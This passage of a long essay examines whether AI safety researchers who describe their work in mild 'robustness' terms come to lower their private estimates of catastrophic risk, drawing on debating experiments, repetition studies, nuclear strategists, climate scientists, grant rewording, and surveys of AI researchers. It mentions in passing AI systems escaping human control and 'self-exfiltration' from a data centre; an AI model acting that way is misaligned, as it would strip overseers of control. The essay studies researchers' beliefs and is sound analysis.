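Hearing the other side's best arguments for an hour did not close the gap. On facts, it narrowed from 7 points to 5. On confidence, it widened from 7 to 8 in the online tournaments, where Schwardmann and colleagues measured it before and after the debates. Chance could account for either change. Debaters did absorb their opponents' case, since they could list more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. When the researchers repeated the factual questions at the online tournaments the next day, about four-fifths of the difference remained, even though the debaters had argued about something else in between.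 The tournaments lasted only two days, so nobody knows how much remained a month later.

The gap on facts was 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to the gap on confidence. A researcher's private estimate of catastrophic risk is an overall judgement of how strong a case is, so it resembles the confidence question more than the factual one, and years in the field may protect it less than researchers would hope. Being aware of the bias may not help much either. When asked to predict the gaps, judges at the online tournaments were nearly right about confidence and expected an even larger gap on facts.

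The cash prizes make it unlikely that debaters were merely showing loyalty to their side, but they don't rule it out, because a small exaggeration costs a debater very little. Under the scoring rule, a report that is three and a half points off lowers the chance of a prize by 0.035², or about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros. When the researchers raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros, the gap on facts stayed the same, while the gap on confidence fell from 9 points to 5. The fall could be due to chance, but it could also mean that some of the debaters' confidence was bravado.

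The effects were also only about 21% as large as the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suspected that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people's views change easily, and that journals favour large effects. The debating figures are probably the better guide for researchers arguing about AI.

Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to an uneven search for reasons. Before the debate, 57% of the arguments that debaters could list were for their own side, and they seem not to have accounted for having searched harder on that side. Timing also matters. In an older experiment from their review, pairs of students argued a fictitious court case. They disagreed more about a fair settlement when they learned their side before reading the evidence than when they learned it afterward. A later replication found an effect about half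 as large. Someone who joins a laboratory that studies reliability and only then reads about AI accidents also takes a side before reading the evidence.

### What a robustness paper argues for

Debaters from the same pool prepared the same motion for 15 minutes, and their views moved in opposite directions depending on which side they had to argue. Motions that produced a large shift on facts also did not tend to produce a large shift on confidence or on the charity question, though this finding is rough because there were only 19 motions. Predicting how writing will affect a researcher's estimate of catastrophe requires knowing what the writing gives reasons for.

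Suppose a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% writes up the experiment with the delivery agent. Her introduction has to convince readers that the problem matters, so she thinks of reasons why such failures are common, hard to notice and expensive, and she believes them all. Each reason also applies to systems far more powerful than a delivery agent, so her estimate should go up if writing the introduction changes it at all.

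In her results section, by contrast, she argues that varying the door colour prevented most of the errors and that the remedy should work elsewhere. If she thinks similar remedies would work on systems able to resist correction, then every reason she finds to trust this one is also a modest reason to think developers will catch dangerous faults in time.

Suppose a reviewer complains that a researcher's paper sounds like science fiction. If the researcher replies that the paper makes no claims about such scenarios, she hasn't argued that they are unlikely. If she adds three paragraphs explaining why sensible people think loss of control is unlikely, she is doing what the debaters did in their 15 minutes. She may need the same arguments again when a dean wants a reassuring public lecture, or when a grant panel asks why it should fund her work ahead of research on extinction.

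| What the researcher argues | Bearing on the chance of catastrophe | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and this matters | Indirect | Slightly up, if any |
| A simple change in training fixes most of the errors | Indirect | Slightly down, if any |
| One can discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios | None, since it concerns how to hold the discussion | None |
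| Extinction is too unlikely to deserve the money | Direct | Down |
| The same flaw in a stronger system could end human control | Direct | Up |

The remark about extreme scenarios in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a claim about method, but a reader can easily mistake it for a forecast. Writers may make the same mistake about their own sentences. Someone who has often explained why it is unhelpful to discuss extreme scenarios may begin to give reasons why those scenarios won't happen, because the two kinds of reason come up in the same conversations.

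Most robustness papers would correspond to the neutral essay in the 39-laboratory test. The students who wrote it addressed the same committee about something other than tuition fees, and were free to leave the fees out. Their views moved less than those of the students who argued for the rise. But they still moved by 0.47 points, and every group wrote an essay, so the experiment can't show that writing about another subject has no effect. The students also wrote only one five-minute essay, whereas a researcher may write about other subjects for ten years.

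### A partial truth and a ready excuse

Cognitive dissonance gives even less reason to expect a change in belief. Festinger and Carlsmith's students told a stranger something they knew was false, and the students in 2024 argued for a policy they strongly opposed. The researcher who wrote the delivery-agent paper believes every sentence of it, so writing it should cause her little discomfort.

Some researchers will still feel uncomfortable. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone but has spent a decade not saying so could reasonably feel like a hypocrite, and psychologists have studied hypocrisy as a distinct source of dissonance. Lowering their estimate of the risk would ease the discomfort, but so would speaking openly, deciding that nobody reads a robustness paper for its author's forecasts, or holding somebody else responsible for warning the public. Research on dissonance has found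 people using the last two kinds of response, making light of the matter and denying responsibility. Lowering the estimate may be the most difficult option for someone who has thought hard about the probability.

Researchers can also avoid dissonance by telling themselves "I do this for influence", and strategic researchers are the most likely to do so. In Festinger's theory, this motive works like the 20 dollars in the 1959 experiment, because it gives them a reason for what they say other than believing it. But the 2024 result is a reason not to rely on it, because students who had been ordered to write shifted their views as much as students who had a choice. If a researcher argues that catastrophe is unlikely in order to gain influence, the motive may not protect their estimate, since the arguments will be just as good afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues varied choice, not payment, so nobody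 has tested on the same scale whether money protects beliefs as it did in 1959.

The paid students in the audience-tuning experiments seem to be evidence on the other side, since they slanted their descriptions of Michael without later misremembering him. But they were choosing a flattering or unflattering way to describe what they had read, while the essay writers had to come up with reasons. That may be why an excuse protected the paid students and not the essay writers, though the experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

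### How much arguing it would take

The debating results allow a rough calculation for a researcher who does argue that catastrophe is unlikely. It is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 - p), because shifts in a probability p can be added up on that scale. A shift of 3.5 percentage points near 50% is about 0.14 in log-odds, and going from 30% to 5% is a shift of 2.1. If none of the effect faded, the researcher would have to prepare a one-sided case about 15 times to move that far, which someone who regularly gives reassuring lectures could do in a few years.

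The effect fades, though. If a fifth of it disappeared every day, as the first day's figure might suggest, a researcher who argued the case daily would level off at a total shift of 0.14/0.2, or 0.7, and an estimate that began at 30% would settle near 18%. One who argued it monthly would be back at 30% before each lecture. Memories usually fade fast at first and more slowly later, so the true shift probably lies between these cases and the one without fading. The calculation also assumes that each round persuades as much as the first, which is unlikely if the researcher repeats the same lecture instead of looking for new reasons.

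The same figures apply more directly to researchers who write for alarmed readers. In a forum post on how AI could escape human control, a researcher gives reasons to think a catastrophe is likely, which is the belief the private estimate measures. Robustness papers usually don't address that question. Even researchers who already agreed with the argument would be affected if writing in favour of one's own view strengthens it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side also scored higher with the judges, so a forum that rewards persuasive posts may give most attention to people who have convinced themselves. If the arguments people make are what change their beliefs, a researcher who publishes robustness papers and spends the evenings arguing online that AI is dangerous should become more worried over the years.

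## What years of using a professional vocabulary do to belief

The debaters who had to defend a side prepared for fifteen minutes, and most of the students who described Michael wrote a single message. Researchers who present their work as robustness do so for years, in papers, talks, grant proposals and conversations. No experiment has followed people for that long. Psychologists have studied repetition within a single session or over a few weeks. Outside the laboratory, members of a few professions have argued about how their own vocabulary affected them.

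### Stating a view many times

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked whether people's opinions become more extreme when they state them repeatedly. In the first study, 150 University of Colorado students gave their views on issues such as nuclear power and capital punishment, judging some issues once and others three or five times. Half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", while the rest marked a nine-point scale. Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support". Students who had chosen between words gave more extreme ratings to the issues they had judged more often. Students who had used the nine-point scale did not, probably because they remembered roughly how strong their earlier answers had been and kept to them.

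In the second study, 61 students said aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue. Their later ratings averaged 7.98 points from the middle of the scale, out of a possible 14, for issues they had not spoken about, and 9.08 for issues they had spoken about five times. Their spoken answers also seemed to include less explanation with each repetition, although that trend could be due to chance.

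This loss of detail could matter more to a researcher than the extra point on the scale. Suppose she tells a conference audience that simple changes in training fix most of these failures, though the same flaw in a much stronger system could be disastrous. By the fifth telling she may have dropped the second half, since nobody in the room asks about it. If she then remembers the short version as her view, her estimate of the danger could fall even though she never said anything false. The nine-point scale suggests a protection against this. A researcher who regularly writes down a figure for the chance of catastrophe has an earlier estimate to hold to.

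But the students were repeating opinions they already held, so they more closely resemble a researcher who tells worried colleagues every week that AI could escape human control. We would expect that researcher to become more worried. Brauer (1995), a follow-up on group discussion, also cites earlier experiments in which people who merely thought about a subject for longer came to hold more extreme views on it. A researcher busy writing robustness papers might avoid this effect because they have less time to think about the risk.

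Downing and colleagues did not claim that the change lasts, and suspected that it fades. It may also be a change in how people answer rather than in their opinion. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considered the possibility that people misread an ambiguous scale and use it to report their confidence. Someone who has said "I'm worried about AI" fifty times may move from "fairly worried" to "very worried" because the answer comes easily, while still putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

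### Hearing a claim many times

People also tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before, even without any evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect is fairly small, at g = 0.37 (g is a close relative of d), after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

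In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. People rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them, but the second encounter produced the largest gain and each later one added less. If a researcher's colleagues often remark that extinction is far-fetched, each of the first few remarks probably has more effect than each later one.

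The effect also fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had 567 people rate repeated and new statements immediately, and then a day, a week and a month later. Over all four occasions, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank from about 0.7 of a point to about 0.4 after a day and less than 0.2 after a month, roughly a fifth of its original size.

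These experiments apply better to what researchers hear and read around them than to their own papers. Someone in a sceptical department may hear "that's science fiction" every month, and someone on an alarmed forum may read just as often that everyone is going to die. Rereading the robustness abstract doesn't make either claim more familiar.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model helps show what would have to be true for the claim about reframing to hold. Its parameters are invented, and no experiment has measured them for AI researchers.

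Suppose a researcher's private estimate of catastrophe starts at 20%. She gives a presentation that implies 2%, and doing so moves her private log-odds 1% of the way towards the figure it implies:

new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.01 × (log-odds of 2% − old log-odds)

The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 2% are −3.89. The first presentation therefore lowers her log-odds by 0.025, which takes her estimate from 20% to 19.6%, a change too small for her to notice or for a survey to detect. After 100 presentations, or ten a year for ten years, 37% of the original gap remains (0.99 to the power of 100), so her log-odds are −2.98 and her estimate is about 5%.

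Now suppose that after each presentation she talks plainly with worried colleagues, and the conversation moves her estimate 3% of the way back towards its starting value. Her estimate falls and then settles near 12%, where the two effects cancel out. Most of the fall happens within 50 rounds, and another hundred make almost no difference.

Finally, suppose she has no such colleagues but the shifts fade as the illusory truth effect did. If she presents once a month and a fifth of each shift remains by the next presentation, the shifts barely accumulate.

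| Presentations so far | Nothing pulls her back | Plain talk after each one | Four-fifths of the shift fades each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.9% | 19.9% |
| 50 | 8.5% | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 19.9% |
| 200 | 2.8% | 11.9% | 19.9% |

In this model, fading and plain talk each return her part of the way to where she began, so the result depends far more on how much of a shift survives until the next presentation than on how strong each presentation is. To reach 5%, she must keep nearly all of every shift for ten years, but the laboratory effects that psychologists have followed for a month mostly didn't last. Using a vocabulary daily might help a shift survive, because people remember what they rehearse, but no one has tested this over years.

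The 2% is the most doubtful of the invented numbers. A lecture arguing that extinction is too unlikely to worry about might well imply 2%, but a robustness paper implies no figure, so the model has no target to pull her towards and her estimate stays at 20%. The model can also raise estimates. A researcher who starts at 20% and writes 100 forum posts implying 60%, with no sceptical friends to talk to, ends up at about 44%.

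### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher who opposed nuclear weapons, attended a workshop on nuclear strategy at a university with a leading centre for the subject. She then spent a year among the strategists as an observer. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she learned their language and how her thinking changed as she did.

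At first she asked questions in ordinary English, and the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple. When she used their acronyms, they took her seriously, but she couldn't express her own concerns in their terms. They called civilian deaths "collateral damage", which kept the dead out of view, and they didn't ordinarily use the word "peace". Their closest term was "strategic stability", and anyone who said "peace" instead sounded like an activist and lost standing as an expert.

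She reports that she began to think in the language as well as speak it, and that the more she took part in these conversations, the less afraid of nuclear war she became. In one example, she read an argument that under a certain arrangement of missiles, a country that attacked first would end up worse off than its victim. This made sense to her only once she realised that the writer was counting the warheads each side had left. By that measure, a country just hit by a thousand nuclear bombs was better off than its attacker. The standfirst of her shorter magazine version, *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, describes this as a shift from the survival of human beings to the survival of weapons.

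Cohn's account is the best first-hand description of what the claim about reframing predicts, and she disliked what was happening to her. It is good evidence that a professional vocabulary affects what people can say without losing their audience, and some evidence that it affects what comes to mind. In her abstract, she writes that people should attend to what a language "allows us to think as well as say", and her example of the warheads shows someone temporarily losing sight of the victims.

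Cohn's account is much weaker evidence about belief. She gives no probability of nuclear war before or after her year, and she doesn't report coming to think that such a war was less likely or less terrible. She went on to publish a fierce criticism of the strategists, so her convictions clearly survived. Her loss of fear looks more like the fading attention described earlier, in which people keep a belief but seldom feel its weight. IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that hosted the conference where she gave the paper, similarly describes her argument as being about a language that let strategists "put off grappling" with the consequences of the weapons.

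Euphemism may not be the main cause. Cohn enjoyed using the jargon, and thought that speaking it put her in the position of a war's planners rather than its victims. Mastering a difficult subject can also make it less frightening, whatever the vocabulary. A researcher who has built a remedy for the delivery agent's errors may feel calmer for the same reason, and might feel as calm after describing it in the language of catastrophe. Cohn's account can't separate these effects, because nobody spent the same year learning the same facts in plain English.

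The vocabularies also differ. "Collateral damage" is a way of mentioning deaths without picturing them, whereas "robustness failure" is a euphemism only when applied to a system that has escaped human control. The parallel with the warheads is more worrying. If a laboratory measures progress by the number of towns in which an agent finds the right door, its members may come to discuss whether AI is getting safer entirely in those terms.

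### Climate scientists and the "pause"

After 1998, an unusually hot year, the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than many people had expected. Opponents of climate policy said that global warming had stopped, and scientists began to write papers about a "pause" or "hiatus". In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists had absorbed their opponents' framing. They thought this could happen even to scientists who knew the opponents' arguments were false and were rebutting them.

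Lewandowsky and colleagues' main evidence was that scientists had treated slow and fast warming differently. According to the summary Lewandowsky posted on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, the slowdown in warming was no different in kind from earlier fluctuations, yet scientists had paid far less attention to short-term variation when warming ran unusually fast for a decade. The summary also includes their argument that greater uncertainty should make people worry more, because it leaves more room for very bad outcomes. Opponents had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. A scientist who responds to critics by stressing uncertainty may therefore reassure readers with something that ought to alarm them.

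Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed three psychological mechanisms, and only some of them involve a change of belief. Under stereotype threat, scientists who know that critics call them alarmists strategically avoid saying anything that would fit the label, which need not change what they believe. Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science* reported that researchers played down future risks for this reason. Under pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what their colleagues think, often because a minority is loud. A scientist who defers to an imaginary sceptical majority could sincerely come to hold a lower estimate. The third-person effect is the tendency to believe that propaganda affects other people more than oneself, and scientists who think they are immune would be slow to notice their own views changing.

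Climate scientists disagreed about whether any of this had happened. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said that the results "strike a chord with me", according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*. Lewandowsky also answered a long critique there by Richard Betts of the UK Met Office, who objected that climate scientists had their own reasons to be interested in the slowdown, since they had studied natural variability for decades. In 2016 John Fyfe and ten other climate scientists, including Michael Mann and Ben Santer, argued in a journal article that the slowdown was real and that the data supported studying it. If they were right, scientists who wrote about a slowdown were describing the temperature record.

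The critics have the stronger argument about the evidence. Lewandowsky and colleagues drew on general findings about how people respond to pressure and on what scientists chose to write about, but they didn't measure what any scientist privately thought. According to a University of Bristol press release, *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, they said contrarian claims had come to "frame the language" of scientists' thinking. The asymmetry supports that as a claim about which questions scientists asked, but supporting it as a claim about what they believed would require a record of their private estimates.

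Climate scientists' published estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled come close to a record of their beliefs. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, put the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C. In 2013, at the height of the talk about a pause in warming, it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C, citing new studies of observed warming. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. So the estimate did dip while the mild framing was popular, but the slow warming was itself evidence that would have lowered an honest estimate. The dip also reversed once better evidence came in, which would have been less likely if the vocabulary had permanently lowered scientists' beliefs.

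### Scientists who reworded their grant proposals

American scientists have recently changed their wording on a larger scale than AI researchers ever did, and under much more obvious pressure. In 2025 federal agencies began to screen research for words connected with diversity, gender and climate. Grist, an environmental news outlet, counted 889 National Science Foundation grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. The foundation also approved fewer climate grants, so rewording explains only part of the fall. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* compares wording more directly, using 1,967 pairs of abstracts for the same medical grants in 2024 and 2025. Diversity words disappeared at ten times the rate of control words.

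It is hard to know how often the research changed along with the words. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose staff were told to have "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from continuing projects. Reviewers compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. In 20, only the wording had changed. In 49, the new summary also changed a stated aim, outcome or other part of the study that concerned the group.

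Xie and colleagues then looked for changes in the projects' clinical trials, which the NIH reviews hadn't edited. Among trials whose eligibility rules had named a population, 7 of 45 had dropped the name by September 2026 where the grant summary had also dropped it, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary was unchanged. The difference may reflect a real change, but the numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance. New trials that named the population were about equally common in both groups, at 6.4% and 6.2%. Xie and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the edited record whether the research had changed.

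Some scientists changed what they wrote without any official telling them to. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, studied economists' working papers, which the government doesn't control. About 11% of the papers used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. After the list of flagged words became public, that share fell by 2.7 percentage points at universities that depend heavily on federal money, relative to other American universities. The fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. About half of it came from papers whose central question was about one of these topics, so some economists may have changed subject, though the estimate of that split is imprecise. On the environment, economists seem to have dropped the flagged words but kept the topic.

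An earlier episode was similar, and more of the evidence comes from the scientists themselves. In 2003 members of Congress attacked a list of NIH grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour, though none lost its funding. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed 82. Half of those surveyed had since removed controversial words from their proposals, and most described this as cosmetic. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one of them wrote. But 24% had gone further and reframed or dropped their studies. About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, and they too had censored their language.

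A change in wording can also alter a scientific claim unintentionally. Ethan Roberts, a technician at the US Department of Agriculture, told Grist how colleagues rewrite a study of weather and soybean disease. Instead of writing that certain conditions cause the disease to behave in some way, they write that it behaves that way under those conditions. Both sentences are true, but the second omits the causal claim. Someone who read only the new version would learn less about climate, and so might its author after enough years of writing this way.

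None of these studies asked scientists what they believed before and after they changed their wording, but the available evidence suggests that their views mostly did not change. In a survey by SciOPS, a panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, 55% had edited keywords. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, a Techdirt article by two of the researchers, reports that almost half of the 280 respondents had reframed research topics and more than a third had abandoned plans for some. Most still had a low opinion of the policies that had prompted the changes. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes "weather extremes" in his proposals and told Grist that "to not name climate change feels dirty", a discomfort he would presumably not feel if the new wording had changed his mind.

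Judging by the laboratory experiments, the scientists in the grant studies were the most likely to resist a change in belief. They knew exactly why they were changing their words, most of them thought the people demanding it were wrong, and they had been doing it for only a year or two. A safety researcher who admires the reviewers and adopts their vocabulary without being openly told to has none of these protections. The grant studies are therefore reassuring about researchers who reword under protest, but they are weak evidence about those who reword willingly.

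Austin Becker, who studies how ports cope with storms and flooding, is the closest to the second kind. During the first Trump administration he began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate", and he told Grist that "we've kind of just stuck with that ever since", through four years when nothing required it. Climate change had motivated the research, and nothing in his account suggests that he now thinks it less serious. But a student who joined his group after the change could work on coastal resilience for years without learning from the group's papers what had motivated the research.

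## What is known about AI researchers

Austin Becker kept using his new vocabulary long after anyone required it, and he apparently remained concerned. Nobody has followed AI researchers as closely as others have followed medical grant-holders. The evidence about them consists of accusations, forum arguments, surveys and resignations. Much of it bears on the first two premises, that some researchers are more worried than their papers convey and that they use the milder wording repeatedly.

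### Accusations of hiding the worry

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its beliefs. (Gabe is Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture with Connor Leahy.) They had discussed a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many of these people, they wrote, wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but thought this was infeasible. In public, these people therefore argued for something more modest and took care not to sound extreme. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even when every sentence was true, because it predictably misled listeners. They thought many in the community privately put the chance of everyone dying above 10% if AGI progress continued.

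Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of ability. They said safety researchers praised these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private view that progress should stop.

The most popular reply to the post objected to the word "lying". The commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that leaving something out isn't usually what people mean by a lie. Other critics said that some of the people accused thought good regulation short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, so they weren't hiding the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. Leahy and Gabe had called Paul Christiano's silence the loudest. He answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers, and his 46% estimate that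 humanity would irreversibly mess up its future had been public for months.

The accusation supports the first premise and counts against the third. Leahy and Gabe heard these worries in private from people who had been speaking tactically in public, so those people had stayed worried despite the tactic. But Leahy and Gabe would have missed anyone who had talked themselves into a lower estimate of the risk, because that person would have no hidden worry to confess and would simply seem to disagree. They do mention that some people, when pressed to state their belief openly, turn out to want to keep racing. A few of those people may once have thought otherwise, but there is no record of their earlier views.

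In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its head Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official answered that the bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. If that official was typical, the guests were adapting their words to a scepticism that most officials don't hold. Soares assumes that the guests were more worried than they sounded. He is probably right about people he knows, though a guest who doesn't mention extinction may just not think it likely.

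Outsiders often can't tell whether a researcher is speaking cautiously or is unsure about the risk. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. He said he didn't know, and recommended audits and controls on computing supplies. People familiar with his views thought the answer concealed how worried he was. But he could also have been telling the truth, since Hinton, asked for a number that same month, put the risk between 0 and 100%.

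The best evidence for the first premise came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon said on leaving Anthropic that senior people choose careful words for the press and voice fear in private. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two colleagues who still worked there backed him up within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing powerful models, agreed and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both supported his claim about fear, but neither mentioned careful wording.

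Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, in which case their public statements would describe more risk than they privately believe exists. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has no such motive. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks a substantial group of lab employees, perhaps not a majority, genuinely share Coxon's views.

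Marks's remark about seniority doesn't fit the simple idea that researchers worry less the longer they work in the field. But Anthropic's senior staff are an unusual group. They include founders who were worried before the company existed, and they have been talking to one another ever since.

### How often researchers choose milder words

The second premise has less support. Nobody seems to have counted how many worried researchers write mainly in robustness terms, or for how long.

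Some researchers clearly use milder wording outside technical papers. Staff at large laboratories generally need permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and they are unlikely to keep it if they produce alarming headlines. Some therefore use jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre, because few editors would put that term in a headline. These researchers know why they are doing it, and at least one regrets that listeners may draw the wrong conclusions about what he thinks. By Bem's reasoning, that awareness should keep the wording from changing their beliefs. Only a small fraction of laboratory safety staff speak to the media, so this rewording is occasional, whereas the premise requires a daily habit.

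Some policy advisers reportedly worry more about AI systems taking control than about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, but they talk to officials about the weapon because officials take it more seriously. The advisers believe in both dangers. If they come to think less about loss of control, it may be because they spend their days on the threat of biological weapons.

The social penalty for sounding worried about AI varies by setting. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record for about an hour each, told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Technical safety research seemed more insulated, partly because figures like Hinton had raised the alarm. She thought the label mainly affected which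 jobs young people chose, a selection effect that need not change anyone's beliefs.

Sun's method comes closer than most to eliciting private estimates, but her most striking result was about work. When asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all the researchers said they had no idea and expected few jobs to be left. Interviews with safety researchers are even less informative about concealment. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledged approaching only people who already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and warned that participants' opinions might have changed in the months between the conversation and the write-up.

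### Whether a laboratory job changes belief

Other people claim that the beliefs themselves change, usually when arguing about whether people worried about AI should work for AI companies. One forum writer, a former News Corp whistleblower, thought that people who join to gain experience will later find reasons to stay, because actions change attitudes faster than attitudes change actions. This writer expected the companies to produce more converts than whistleblowers. Others replied that several OpenAI employees had already spoken out, and that one whistleblower might do more good than several converts do harm.

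A researcher with experience inside a laboratory described the pressures on safety work there in more detail. Employees gain from research that also improves the product. When a method works, they have little reason to ask how it would fail on a far more powerful system. They trust visible experiments over abstract arguments and easily come to see their contribution as a series of small improvements to something large. The researcher also said that employees overrate their inside knowledge, citing as evidence that typical employees underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its failures will be.

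Another commenter replied that many people outside the laboratories also underestimate AI's progress, so that part of the evidence doesn't show that working in a laboratory is the cause. The researcher thought that LessWrong distorts judgement in roughly the opposite direction, though it is closer to sane, and advised people to spend time in both places. Most of these pressures are unrelated to vocabulary, since an employee who wrote about extinction all day would still want the company to do well. The habit of trusting experiments over arguments is the most closely related to reframing, because researchers are rewarded for it when they write robustness papers.

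Friendship could be a stronger influence. The more people like their colleagues, the more uncomfortable they find it to believe that those colleagues are doing something terrible. One commenter compared this to some conservative Supreme Court justices drifting left over decades in Washington, supposedly because that is where their friends are. The usual reply is that outsiders who work with AI companies mostly meet the companies' safety staff, who aren't generally doing anything terrible.

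Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is the best-known researcher to have described a motive that held down his own estimate of AI risk. He knew the arguments about losing control of AI for years but took them to heart only in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and he attributed the delay partly to wanting to feel good about his work. Such first-hand accounts are rare. However, he hadn't been hiding a worry behind technical language, his estimate went up, and the motive he describes would also affect a researcher whose papers never used mainstream terms such as "robustness".

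Lambert thinks the distortion makes people more alarmed. He writes that people at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy", and that living among them will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. The audience-tuning experiments predict this for people who talk mainly to worried colleagues. But Lambert is comparing the employees' estimates of the chance of extinction with his own, which is close to zero. Someone who put the chance at 20% would find their estimates much less distorted.

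### Shlegeris and the well-informed audience

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which looks for cheap ways for AI companies to reduce catastrophic risk. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he agrees that working with company staff can make people too friendly to the companies, but thinks it also improves their thinking because the audience knows the subject. His listeners notice when he bluffs and can challenge weak steps in his arguments, and he expects to change his mind as a result of talking to them. Campaigners for radical change speak to politicians and the public, who know less and pay less attention, so the campaigners focus on what grabs people, and he thinks many of them have become sloppy.

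The audience Shlegeris describes is also the kind that should change a speaker's views most, because people in the audience-tuning experiments drifted towards the views of listeners whom they trusted and who knew the topic. Shlegeris would say that he is learning from his listeners, and he may be, depending on what they are experts in. Company staff know a great deal about today's models and about what their managers will agree to, but it is harder to say whether they know more than anyone else about human extinction. One critic of the post remarked that most of the advantages it lists would apply even better to a physicist. Shlegeris added that he works outside the companies, and that working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement.

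Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that "moderates" are people selected for believing moderate-sounding things. He gave two examples from people around Open Philanthropy. A forecast based on comparisons with biology had put the median date for AGI at 2050, and Joseph Carlsmith had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5%. Yudkowsky accepted readers' correction that he had misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's calculation. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

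Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a poor example of mainstream vocabulary moderating a researcher's beliefs. He wrote explicitly about existential catastrophe, for readers who took it seriously, so the vocabulary of robustness can't have produced the low figure. If Yudkowsky is right that social influence kept it low, that influence probably came from the people around Carlsmith.

Another reader, who separated moderate strategies from moderate beliefs, votes for whichever party seems less bad at the time but holds a collection of opinions that no party would adopt. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and writes papers on unfamiliar inputs also has a moderate strategy without moderate beliefs. Yudkowsky's selection argument is about moderate beliefs, so it provides little evidence about what happens to people who adopt only the strategy.

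### What the surveys asked

Anonymous surveys should come closer to researchers' private estimates than papers do, because respondents' careers don't depend on their answers. The largest are by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish at leading conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) summarises its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 answers, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

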